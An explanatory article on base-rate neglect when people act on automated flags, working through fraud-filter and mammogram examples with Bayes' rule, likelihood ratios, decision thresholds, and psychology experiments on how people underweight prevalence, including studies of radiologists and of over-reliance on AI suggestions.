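# Base-rate neglect when people act on automated flags

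## What does a flag tell you when the thing it looks for is rare?

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging whether a particular case is an example of it. The error matters wherever a machine sorts through many cases and flags a few for a person to review. For example, software may flag a mammogram as suspicious, or a bank's filter may hold back a payment, and someone has to decide what the flag means. That depends in good part on the base rate, which is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that really are cancer or fraud. Doctors call this share the prevalence, and statisticians call it the prior probability.

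If the base rate is low enough, most flags are false even when the system is accurate by ordinary standards.

### Ten frauds in ten thousand payments

Suppose a bank's filter screens 10,000 payments and 10 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. The filter flags 90% of the fraudulent payments. This is its hit rate, which medical writers call sensitivity and computer scientists call recall. The filter also flags 2% of the harmless payments, and this is its false-alarm rate. (Medical papers usually give the other side of that figure, the 98% of harmless cases that a test leaves alone, and call it specificity.)

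| | Fraudulent | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of the 209 flagged payments, 9 are frauds, so the flag's predictive value is 4.3% and its false discovery rate is 95.7%. Of the 9,791 payments that the filter let through, one is a fraud, a false omission rate of about 0.01%, so an operator also learns something when a payment isn't flagged. The filter sorts 9,799 of the 10,000 payments correctly, and the bank could truthfully describe it as 98% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

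The hit rate comes from reading down the first column of the table, and the predictive value from reading across the first row. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, connects the first to research and the second to diagnosis. Researchers measure a test's hit rate, or sensitivity, on people whom a more authoritative test has already sorted into ill and well. A doctor with a positive result doesn't know which column the patient belongs to, and so needs the predictive value.

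*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical treatment of systems that screen whole populations, gives the expected number of flags as the number of targets times the hit rate, plus the number of innocent people times the false-alarm rate. Ten frauds can produce at most ten true flags, but the expected number of false flags grows with every harmless payment screened. A better hit rate would therefore hardly help the bank. Raising it from 90% to 100% would lift the predictive value from 4.3% to only 4.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate instead would nearly double it.

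### The same calculation in odds

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is the general form of this count:

predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Most people will find the version in odds easier to use. Odds compare the real cases with the harmless ones instead of with the total, so 10 frauds in 10,000 payments become odds of 10 to 9,990, or 1:999. The filter flags 90% of the left-hand number and 2% of the right-hand number. Dividing 0.90 by 0.02 gives 45, the likelihood ratio, and the rule becomes

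odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Here the odds after a flag are 45:999, or about 1:22. Dividing 45 by 45 + 999 converts them back to a probability, which is again 4.3%. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) teach eye doctors the same steps in *Likelihood ratios*, using the terms pretest odds and posttest odds.

In this form the machine's contribution stands apart from everything else. A likelihood ratio of 45 is strong evidence, and the flag really has made fraud much more likely than it was. It was just very unlikely to begin with. Put the same filter, with the same settings, in front of other streams of payments and its flags come to mean quite different things:

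| Base rate | Frauds in 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |

With the base rate in the top row, an operator opens about 22 harmless payments for every fraud, and with the one in the bottom row, about 11 frauds for every harmless payment. The flag is as likely to be right as wrong when the base rate is 1 in 46, or about 2.2%.

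The table assumes that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same as the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges that a study's design and population can change them. Trevethan objects to treating any of these figures as a fixed property of a test. That objection seems right, since frauds may well be cruder and easier to catch where fraud is common than where it is rare. But the rates would have to change enormously to close a gap like the one between 4.3% and 92%.

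Flags from real systems are often much weaker than those from this imaginary filter. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* works through the figures for software that checks electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The hit rate is 79% and the false-alarm rate 20.5%, so the likelihood ratio is a little under 4. In a study population where 8.4% had the condition, 1,000 tests would give about 66 true flags and 188 false ones. About three in four flags would be wrong, even though the condition was more common in this population than it would be in ordinary screening.

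In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how large the likelihood ratio must be for a flag to be right at least half the time. The minimum is 9 at a base rate of 10%, about 32 at 3%, and 99 at 1%. The paper is about the software that American courts use to label defendants "high risk" before trial. In most jurisdictions, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony, and Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. At a 3% base rate, even with a ratio of 6, the label is right only about 16% of the time.

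Rescaling the scores does not help. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged. Raising the cut-off can help because false alarms then fall quickly, but more real cases are missed. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a cut-off high enough to make nearly every flag true would also leave hardly any flags.

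### What exactly is the mistake?

Only 4.3% of the 209 flagged payments are frauds. Someone who believes that a flagged payment is 90% likely to be a fraud has confused that likelihood with the share of frauds that the filter flags. For the 90% belief to be right at this base rate, the filter would have to raise only one false flag in the 10,000 payments, instead of 200.

Trevethan traces the mistake of reading a hit rate as a predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) to what logicians call confusion of the inverse, and illustrates it with an obvious case: a dog is likely to have four legs, but that doesn't make a four-legged animal likely to be a dog. The mistake is much harder to spot with medical tests. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast screening, in which 1% of women have cancer and the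 test flags 80% of those who do (the hit rate) and 10% of those who don't. About 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but some people, including physicians, mistakenly give the hit rate as the answer. Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Pollanen, for example, uses "hit rate" to mean the predictive value.

A high hit rate is easy to achieve, since a system that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. One test for shoulder pain in Trevethan's comparison flagged 96% of the people with the condition and 93% of the people without it, and only 15% of the people it flagged had the condition.

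Von Felten and colleagues define base-rate neglect as underweighting the base rate, which includes partial neglect as well as ignoring it entirely. The degree of neglect can be modelled by raising the prior odds to a power *w* between 0 and 1 before multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. When *w* is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the flagged payment has a 4.3% chance of being fraudulent. When *w* is 0, the prior odds become 1:1 whatever the base rate, and the same payment seems 98% likely to be fraudulent. When *w* is 0.5, the estimate is about 59%, which takes the base rate into account but still badly underweights it.

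The algebra also gives the direction of the error. Underweighting pulls every prior towards even odds, so it inflates belief when real cases are in the minority and deflates it when they are in the majority. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, who called the error "insensitivity to prior probability of outcomes", report both halves at once: people who read an uninformative sketch of a man put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whether he came from a group with 70% engineers or 30%. (Somebody who just repeats the hit rate crosses over at a different point. With the bank's filter, 90% happens to be the correct answer at a base rate of one in six. It is too high below that and too low above.)

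Ignoring the base rate can also make people underestimate the chance of fraud, an error that gets less attention but can also do harm. Suppose the filter runs in a special unit that receives only payments other staff already distrust, and 80% of them are frauds. A flagged payment there has a 99.4% chance of being a fraud, so a person who says 90% is not far off. The error is larger for payments the filter does not flag. Out of 10,000 payments, it would pass 2,760, of which 800, or 29%, would be frauds. An investigator who ignored the base rate would estimate about 9% and might approve them.

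### A wrong belief and a sensible check

Suppose a clerk at the original bank opens every one of the 209 flagged payments. That alone doesn't show that she has neglected the base rate. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes the point for doctors: the probability of disease after a test expresses a belief, and a decision to treat has to weigh that belief against drawbacks and benefits.

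If missing a fraud costs 50 times as much as a needless check, ignoring all the flags costs as much as 450 needless checks, because it lets nine frauds through. Opening all the flagged payments wastes only 200 checks. The clerk should therefore open them all, even though any one of them is almost certainly fine.

The general rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, who worked it out for medical treatment, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Let B be what acting gains if the case is real, and H what acting loses if the case is harmless. At probability *p*, acting pays when *p* × B is greater than (1 − *p*) × H, and the two sides balance at

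threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

With B/H at 50, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%, and a payment at 4.3% is well above it. With this filter and these costs, checking every flag remains worthwhile until the base rate falls below about 1 in 2,250.

The rule also works in reverse, so a person's threshold for acting implies how they weigh a missed case against a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer is above 10%. This doctor in effect counts a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues expect the threshold to vary, since a younger man with children at school may want the biopsy at a risk that an older man who dislikes invasive procedures would accept, and both choices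 can be reasonable even if the two men agree on the risk.

Acting on alarms can be right even when nearly all of them are false. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies this reasoning to panic and other bodily defences. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, then fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance that a lion made the noise is above 1%. When an animal runs from noises right at that threshold, there will be no lion 99 times in 100, even though the animal's defences are working properly.

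So acting on a weak flag does not by itself show base-rate neglect. The clerk would open the payment whether she thought the flag had a 4.3% or a 90% chance of being right. Finding out which she believes requires asking her for the probability, or changing the costs until the two beliefs lead to different actions.

The harm from the wrong belief also becomes clear when the next step changes. Suppose the next step is to freeze the customer's account and call the police, and the bank considers doing that to an innocent customer exactly as bad as letting a fraud go. B and H are now equal, so the threshold is 50%. A clerk who believes the chance of fraud is 4.3% holds off and looks further, while a clerk who believes it is 90% goes ahead, and 200 of the 209 customers she reports are innocent. Pollanen measures the courts' "high risk" labels against the same 50% threshold, borrowed only as an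 analogy from the legal standard of "more likely than not".

A clerk can also arrive at 90% through automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves or to use it in place of one's own search for information. This bias leads people both to act on wrong flags and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag, and according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* it affects experts as well as novices. Base-rate neglect is a different error and can occur without a machine. A clerk with automation bias may say 90%, even though she knows that fraud is rare, because she thinks the filter almost never raises a false alarm. If her colleague knows the 2% false-alarm rate but forgets that it applies to 9,990 harmless payments, he may give the same answer through base-rate neglect.

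## Why do people give base rates too little weight?

The classic evidence for base-rate neglect comes from experiments in the 1970s. Researchers gave people a base rate and some evidence about a particular case, then asked for a probability.

### Engineers, taxicabs and a rare disease

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the group was 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

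Nobody knows exactly how strongly a love of mathematical puzzles points to engineering, but the experiment doesn't require knowing it. A description has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, so that ratio cancels when you divide one group's odds by the other's. This leaves the ratio of the prior odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44. If a description justifies an answer of 50% in the group with 30 engineers, it justifies 84% in the group with 70. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

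These people had understood the base rates. When the questionnaire asked about a man picked at random and gave no description of him, they answered 30% and 70%, which is correct. But even a worthless description displaced those figures. (The uninformative sketch mentioned earlier, which drew answers of 50% from both groups, comes from this experiment.)

The taxicab problem replaces the character sketches with numbers. *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1977) describes a version in which a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and when the court tests him he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. Multiplying the prior odds of 15:85 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 12:17 that the cab was Blue, a probability of 41%, so it was still more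 likely to be Green. Several hundred people answered slightly different versions of the question, and in every version both the median answer and the most common one were 80%. When the question leaves out the witness, almost everyone correctly answers 15%.

Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave such problems mostly to applicants taking the Hebrew University's entrance exams, who had good reason to try hard. On the cab problem, 36% of them answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% came close to 41%. She also reviewed versions that reversed the order of the information, changed the base rate, or made the witness less reliable, and the typical answer still matched the witness's stated reliability.

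In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. According to Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*, 45% of these Harvard clinicians answered 95%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* uses the question as a standard example.

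### What are people doing instead?

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by representativeness. For example, they judge how likely a man is to be an engineer by how much he resembles a typical engineer. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1974 that base rates don't affect this resemblance, since a man looks just as much like a typical engineer whether engineers are common or rare.

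If people judge likelihood by similarity, they should rank possibilities by similarity even when the base rates point the other way. Kahneman and Tversky tested this with a sketch of Tom W., a student with a need for order, a dull writing style and a fondness for corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to their typical student. A second group, 114 graduate students of psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them. A third estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

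The psychology students didn't even trust the sketch, which supposedly came from projective personality tests. They thought predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time. In a follow-up, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions from descriptions like these were right 55% of the time, and another group 27%. People in the 27% group were rightly less confident, but their rankings were no closer to the base rates.

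Representativeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the cab problem involves no stereotype. Tversky and Kahneman accepted this in 1977 and described the neglect as a more general phenomenon.

Another possible explanation is the inverse fallacy, in which people mistake the hit rate for the predictive value. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier work in which clinicians often confused the two and found the correct predictive value only 10% of the time.

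Answers to the cab problem can't show whether people commit the inverse fallacy or simply neglect the base rate, because both errors give 80%. A person may just repeat the witness's hit rate, or may properly compare the 80% hit rate with the 20% false-alarm rate and forget only that Blue cabs are rare. The two errors give different answers to the breast-screening question, which has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The inverse fallacy gives 80%, while leaving out only the base rate gives 89%. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy should also give the same answer whatever the false-alarm rate is.

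Bar-Hillel gave people a problem that had no hit rate to repeat. She told them that 80% of young adults in a study were married and 20% were single, and that the percentage of suicides was three times as high among the single. She then asked how many of 100 suicides were single people. The answer is 43, but the median and most common answer was 75, which would be right if the two groups were the same size. The inverse fallacy may well account for many wrong answers about medical tests, but people can neglect a base rate without it.

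Tversky and Kahneman later proposed that people think in terms of causes, and so give little weight to a base rate that doesn't seem to cause anything. The share of Blue cabs in a city doesn't make any particular Blue cab more likely to hit someone. So they changed one sentence of the cab problem to say that the two companies were about the same size, but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents and Blue cabs in 15%. The correct answer is still 41%. Of the 69 people who saw the original, 45% answered 80%, compared with 18% of the 72 who saw the new version. The median answer fell to 55% in the new version, presumably because people now pictured Green drivers as reckless.

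Tversky and Kahneman also describe an experiment by Ajzen in which people judged whether a student had passed an exam. Some heard that 75% of the class had passed, or that 75% had failed, which suggests an easy exam or a hard one. This moved their estimates by 34 percentage points. Others heard that a researcher had deliberately chosen a sample in which 75% had passed or failed. The same percentages moved their estimates by only 12 points.

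Bar-Hillel prefers to explain the neglect by relevance, with causality as one source of it. She argues that people combine two pieces of information if they seem equally relevant, and otherwise let the more relevant one dominate. This implies that people should give base rates more weight when the other evidence seems less relevant, which she also tested. She replaced the witness with a pedestrian who remembers hearing an intercom, which 80% of the smaller company's cabs have and 20% of the larger company's. The numbers were the same as before, but the median answer was 48%.

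Making the base rate seem causal had less consistent results. In one of her problems, a pumping station has two motors, and motor B has caused 15% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time identifies B as the cause. The median estimate of the probability that B was at fault was 40%, close to the correct answer of 41%. But when she put the same figures into five different stories, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%. No one had a theory that could predict how relevant a base rate would seem.

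People may also give base rates too little weight because a vivid witness uses up their limited attention. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, develops a similar account from an experiment he ran in 1988. In it, 48 people each solved 12 problems with the same underlying structure, some about balls drawn from urns and others about taxis. They leaned towards the prior in the urn problems and towards the evidence in the taxi problems. Kopp suggests that urns draw attention to chance, whereas a witness draws it to the particular case. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that attention was responsible because it didn't measure attention.

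There is also some evidence that people see the base rate and reject it. Bar-Hillel reports a study by Lyon and Slovic in which people chose among three reasoned statements about the cab problem: only the base rate matters, only the witness matters, or both do. Half chose the witness alone. If they had merely overlooked the base rate, reading the correct argument should have helped.

People can use two uncertain numbers at once, so base-rate neglect isn't simply an inability to do so. When Bar-Hillel told people about two witnesses who disagreed, one 80% reliable and the other 70%, nearly everyone gave an answer between 50% and 60%. But they seem to have wrongly averaged the testimonies. When both witnesses said Green, 24 out of 29 people answered 75%, the average of the two reliabilities, even though two independent witnesses who agree should be more convincing than either alone.

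### How much weight do they give it?

The economist David Grether proposed an equation in 1980 that measures the neglect without assuming any particular cause:

log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. In Bayes' rule, *a* and *b* are both 1. A person underweights the base rate if *a* is below 1 and the evidence if *b* is below 1. When *b* is 1, *a* is the power *w* introduced earlier, so for the bank's filter, *a* = 0.5 again gives a belief of about 59%, and *a* = 0 gives about 98%.

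The equation lets us compare experiments that look quite different. The values of *a* below are rough because they come from group averages or medians and, in the cab and motor problems, rest on the assumption that people weighed the evidence correctly. In the scholarship problem, also by Tversky and Kahneman, people heard that either 5% or 40% of pupils won scholarships, then judged a pupil's chances from a short description.

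| Problem | Typical answer | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of cabs are Blue | 80% | 0 |
| 30% or 70% of the men are engineers | 50% or 55% | 0.1 |
| 5% or 40% of pupils win scholarships | 25% or 50% | 0.4 |
| 15% of cab accidents involve Blue cabs | 55% | 0.7 |
| Motor B causes 15% of breakdowns | 40% | 1.0 |

More systematic estimates come from experiments in which people see balls or poker chips drawn from a container and judge which of two containers they came from. The pooled estimate of *a* is 0.60 (standard error 0.066). In the experiments that paid people for accuracy, it was lower, at 0.43, so the neglect doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort.

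If *a* were 0.60 for the bank's filter, and the clerk weighed the flag itself correctly, she would put the chance of fraud at about 42%. With *a* at 0.43, she would put it at about 70%. These figures extrapolate far from the original estimates, since Grether's own experiment used priors of a third, a half and two thirds, and the same *a* may not apply at 1 in 1,000. The limited evidence on extreme base rates isn't reassuring, because Tversky and Kahneman report that base rates like 1:99 have a small effect on people's answers, but that the answers are furthest from the correct values there.

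### Is it really neglect?

In a 1996 review, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that people usually give base rates some weight, and that how much depends on the task. He was objecting to the textbook claim that people ignore base rates. The original data support him. The gap between 50% and 55% in the engineer experiment was small but statistically reliable, and the values of *a* in the table range from 0 to 1, so "ignore" is too strong a word for most of these results. But partial neglect is enough to cause large errors with rare events. Even with an *a* of 0.60, a person would judge a 4.3% chance of fraud to be 42%.

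An older finding seems to point in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and others found that people who saw balls or chips drawn from a container adjusted their estimates too little, a pattern they called conservatism. Suppose a signal appears 60% of the time if one hypothesis is true and 25% of the time if another is, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If the signal appears in seven of twelve trials, the first hypothesis is 95% likely, but the median answer in a 1992 experiment by Griffin and Tversky was 60%.

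How can people cling to their starting point and also neglect the base rate? Bar-Hillel thought conservatism was a by-product of the task, because an experimenter who controls the strength of the evidence and the base rate can produce whichever error she likes. Kopp thinks that urn problems make people rely on the prior. Grether's equation suggests a simpler answer, which is that *a* and *b* can both be below 1. The pooled estimate of 0.60 comes from the same kind of experiment that produced conservatism, so people in those experiments were underweighting the prior as well. They moved too little because they underweighted the evidence even more, especially when it was strong. (The individual results are not unanimous. Of seven such studies that varied the prior, five found that people used it too little and two that they used it too much.)

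When a flag is meant to find something rare, underrating the base rate pushes the estimate up and underrating the evidence pushes it down. If the clerk has an *a* of 0.60 and a *b* of 0.5, she underrates the filter as well as the base rate, and her estimate falls from 42% to about 10%. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it would be 0.7%, which is far too low. Someone can therefore give an answer close to 4.3% without reasoning correctly, and a researcher has to vary the base rate and the strength of the evidence separately to check how they reasoned.

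In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* (2023), Branch and Hegdé reject the search for a single cause and conclude that the errors come from a mixture of causes that changes with the problem. They asked 23 people without relevant expertise to judge the chance of cancer after a computer had read a mammogram, of drunkenness after a breathalyser test, and of an enemy sniper after two kinds of drone report. The base rate, the false-alarm rate, the system's verdict and the other factors they analysed together explained only 30% to 45% of the variation in answers, and no single factor explained more than 53% of the explained variation.

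That conclusion fits the experiments above, but the analysis only partly supports it. The sample was small, and the analysis measured how much each number influenced people's answers, not how much each contributed to their errors. Even if people gave the base rate half the weight they should, it would still explain some of the variation in their answers.

Outside the laboratory, people can also weigh the base rate correctly but have the wrong base rate in mind. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* asked doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about common situations in primary care. The practitioners overestimated the probability of disease before the test as well as after it. Similarly, a clerk who wrongly believes that 5% of payments are fraudulent will misread the filter's flags even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

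### A second base rate to neglect

Everything so far concerns how common the real cases are. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, a single-author preprint from August, argues that people can also fail to allow for how common the *evidence* is. Bayes' rule requires both corrections:

chance of fraud given a flag = hit rate × share of payments that are frauds ÷ share of payments that the filter flags

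For the bank this is 0.90 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0209, or 4.3%. Classical base-rate neglect gives too little weight to the base rate, 0.001. Shavit's "second axis" is giving too little weight to the overall flag rate, 0.0209. In his model, each of these two corrections has its own weight, which is 1 if a person makes the correction in full and 0 if the person skips it. Skipping both leaves the hit rate of 90%, which is the inverse fallacy. Giving each a weight of 0.5 produces about 20%.

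Someone who makes only the second error will overrate evidence that turns up often. Imagine two filters whose flags are both right 4.3% of the time. The first has raised 209 flags and caught 9 frauds, while the second has raised 2,090 and caught 90. Their flags deserve equal trust, but a clerk who judges each filter by how many frauds she remembers it catching, without allowing for how many flags it raises, will trust the second more. Psychologists who study how people learn that one thing predicts another have reported this kind of error since about 1980, under the name "cue-density effect". Shavit's contribution is to put it in the same equation as base-rate neglect, though he acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the effect.

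Shavit also explains why many experiments could not have detected the second error. If people only have to say whether a flagged payment is more likely to be fraudulent or harmless, the share of payments flagged divides both probabilities and cancels out, which is also why Grether's equation has no term for it. Shavit proposes asking for ratings instead, and varying the frequency of the evidence and the frequency of the outcome separately. Nobody has run that experiment yet, so we don't know whether people have two separate weights or whether one would describe them just as well.

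## Do people neglect the base rate when the evidence comes from a machine?

The experiments described so far mostly gave people evidence from character sketches, witnesses or balls drawn from urns. Replacing the witness with software doesn't change the arithmetic, but people also have opinions about software, so it is harder to tell whether they are neglecting the base rate or trusting the machine too much.

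### Two ways to believe 59%

Suppose a bank clerk says that a flagged payment has a 59% chance of being fraudulent, when the correct answer is 4.3%. In Grether's equation, she could have reached 59% either by giving the prior odds half their proper weight (*a* = 0.5) and the flag its proper weight, or by giving the prior odds their proper weight and the flag nearly twice its proper weight (*b* of about 1.9). In the second case, she would be treating the flag as if its likelihood ratio were about 1,420 instead of 45. That would make sense if she thought the filter raised about 6 false flags in 10,000 payments, when it really raises 200.

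Her answer can't tell the bank which mistake she made, and neither can a hundred more answers about the same stream of payments. The bank has to change the base rate and leave the filter alone:

| Base rate | Correct answer | Clerk who underweights the prior | Clerk who overrates the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.45% | 31% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 59% | 59% |
| 1% | 31% | 82% | 93% |

When fraud becomes ten times as common, the odds that a flagged payment is fraudulent should rise about tenfold. The clerk who overrates the filter raises her estimate of the odds by about that much, although all her answers are too high. The clerk who underweights the prior raises hers only about threefold.

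Researchers also need to vary the quality of the filter. Otherwise they can't distinguish excessive faith in the machine from a general habit of saying "probably fraud."

Records from real workplaces rarely allow either comparison. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for RisCanvi, the software that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with only 3.2% of its ratings, yet only 18% of the inmates it labels high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't establish base-rate neglect, because the 3.2% covers all the ratings, including low-risk ones, which will usually be right if reoffending is uncommon. The system also doesn't show officials the 18% figure, so they probably don't know it. They may be neglecting the base rate or overrating the software, or they may just find it easier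 to confirm a rating than to change it.

### What do radiologists make of a flag without an image?

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) reports an experiment that varied both the base rate and the quality of the CAD software. CAD, or computer-aided detection, looks for signs of disease in medical images. The researchers recruited 28 practising radiologists at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. Each judged 20 imaginary mammograms without seeing any images. For each mammogram, a screen gave the share of patients with breast cancer, the software's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and its result, positive or negative. The radiologists then used a slider to estimate the percentage chance of cancer.

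The base rate was 0.5% or 5%, and the false-alarm rate was 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%. The hit rate was 95% for some radiologists and 100% for others. With the two possible verdicts, these rates made 40 combinations. In a second experiment, 25 people without medical training worked through all 40 combinations twice.

On average, the radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high and the lay people's were 37 points too high. But the correct answer averaged about 5% and was below 18% in 38 of the 40 combinations, so there was much more room to overestimate than to underestimate. Someone who put the slider in the middle every time would have been about 45 points too high. Some of the overestimation may therefore have come from people choosing answers nearer the middle of the scale when they were unsure.

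The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much each factor had affected the radiologists' answers. The software's output and its false-alarm rate both had clear effects, but the base rate had no statistically significant effect.

Complete neglect would produce this result, but partial neglect could too. Raising the base rate from 0.5% to 5% should have raised the answers by only about 8 points on average, and the radiologists' errors had a standard deviation of 31 points. With 560 answers, the regression would probably have detected an 8-point effect, but it could easily have missed a 4-point effect. So the radiologists probably underweighted the base rate, but the experiment can't show that they ignored it.

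The base rate did have a significant effect on the lay people's estimates, which somewhat surprised the researchers. The effect may have been significant simply because the lay people gave 2,000 estimates, which made small effects easier to detect. The lay people overestimated by more than the radiologists did, but the difference between the groups did not vary significantly from one combination to another.

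Someone who ignored the base rate completely and made no other mistake would have overestimated by about 34 points on average, close to the average overestimate in both groups. The researchers nevertheless concluded that base-rate neglect could not fully explain the errors. They reasoned that if it did, a statistical model that included the base rate would be indistinguishable from one that left it out, but the two models differed significantly. That result is hard to reconcile with the regression, in which the base rate made no significant difference. The researchers did not publish the details of the model comparison.

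A simpler result supports their conclusion better. If software catches every cancer, a negative result means that the patient doesn't have cancer, whatever the base rate and false-alarm rate. Someone who ignored the base rate would still correctly answer zero. So would someone who committed the inverse fallacy, since no woman with cancer gets a negative result. But both groups gave answers well above zero in these cases. Some of the overestimation therefore arose where base-rate neglect would produce none, so the match with the 34 points is partly a coincidence.

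The researchers also blamed two other errors. They thought the radiologists gave the software's result too much weight, and they found that the radiologists took the false-alarm rate into account after a positive result but not after a negative one. The second error can't have mattered much here, because after a negative result the false-alarm rate makes no difference if the hit rate is 100%, and the correct answer never rises above 5% if the hit rate is 95%.

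The lay people also decided whether to call each patient back for more tests. They did so 83% of the time after a positive result and 38% of the time after a negative one. They often recalled patients who had no chance of having cancer, which can't be justified no matter how they weighed missed cancers against needless tests. High recall rates alone could have reflected caution, like that of the clerk who sensibly opens every flagged payment.

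The set-up was artificial, since real radiologists can look at the mammogram and a hospital would be unlikely to buy software that flagged 95% of healthy women. This was deliberate, so that the software's result would be the only evidence about the particular patient. But the set-up did not include an equally reliable human colleague for comparison, so it can't show whether people neglect base rates more when the evidence comes from a machine.

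### Is over-reliance on AI the same error?

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, a 2025 workshop paper by Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, argues that over-reliance on AI is a form of base-rate neglect. Over-reliance means accepting a system's suggestions with little or no further thought. Researchers usually measure it by counting how many of the system's wrong suggestions people accept, which requires knowing which ones were wrong. If an AI system predicts that a job candidate will stay for more than three years, nobody can confirm it for three years. Mikhaylova and colleagues therefore want to judge the reasoning behind a decision instead of its outcome.

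They treat the AI's suggestion as evidence that the person should use Bayes' rule to combine with a prior, such as the share of managers in that field who stay for three years. On their account, people over-rely on the suggestion when they leave out the prior. People may tacitly treat the two outcomes as equally likely, or commit the inverse fallacy and take the hit rate as the answer.

Treating cancer and health as equally likely gives a different answer from the inverse fallacy, and the difference is greatest when the machine is bad. If software flags 95% of women with cancer and also 95% of women without it, a flag provides no information, so the probability that a flagged woman has cancer is just the base rate. A person who makes the first error will say 50%, and a person who commits the inverse fallacy will say 95%.

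This account also helps explain why warning people that a system is unreliable may do little good. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that people tend to judge how good the evidence is when they are asked how likely the outcome is. Poor evidence makes them less confident in their prediction, but they don't move it towards the base rate, as Kahneman and Tversky found in their follow-up to the Tom W. experiment. Mikhaylova and colleagues therefore want systems to ask users for the probability of the outcome, and they propose an interface that would calculate the posterior probability for them.

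Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reanalysed an experiment on forensic decisions and found that biased reasoning may vary from case to case rather than being a stable tendency of the person. This fits the earlier evidence that the weight people gave the base rate changed with the story around the numbers. If this is right, an employer can't solve the problem by identifying clerks who neglect base rates and moving them to other work.

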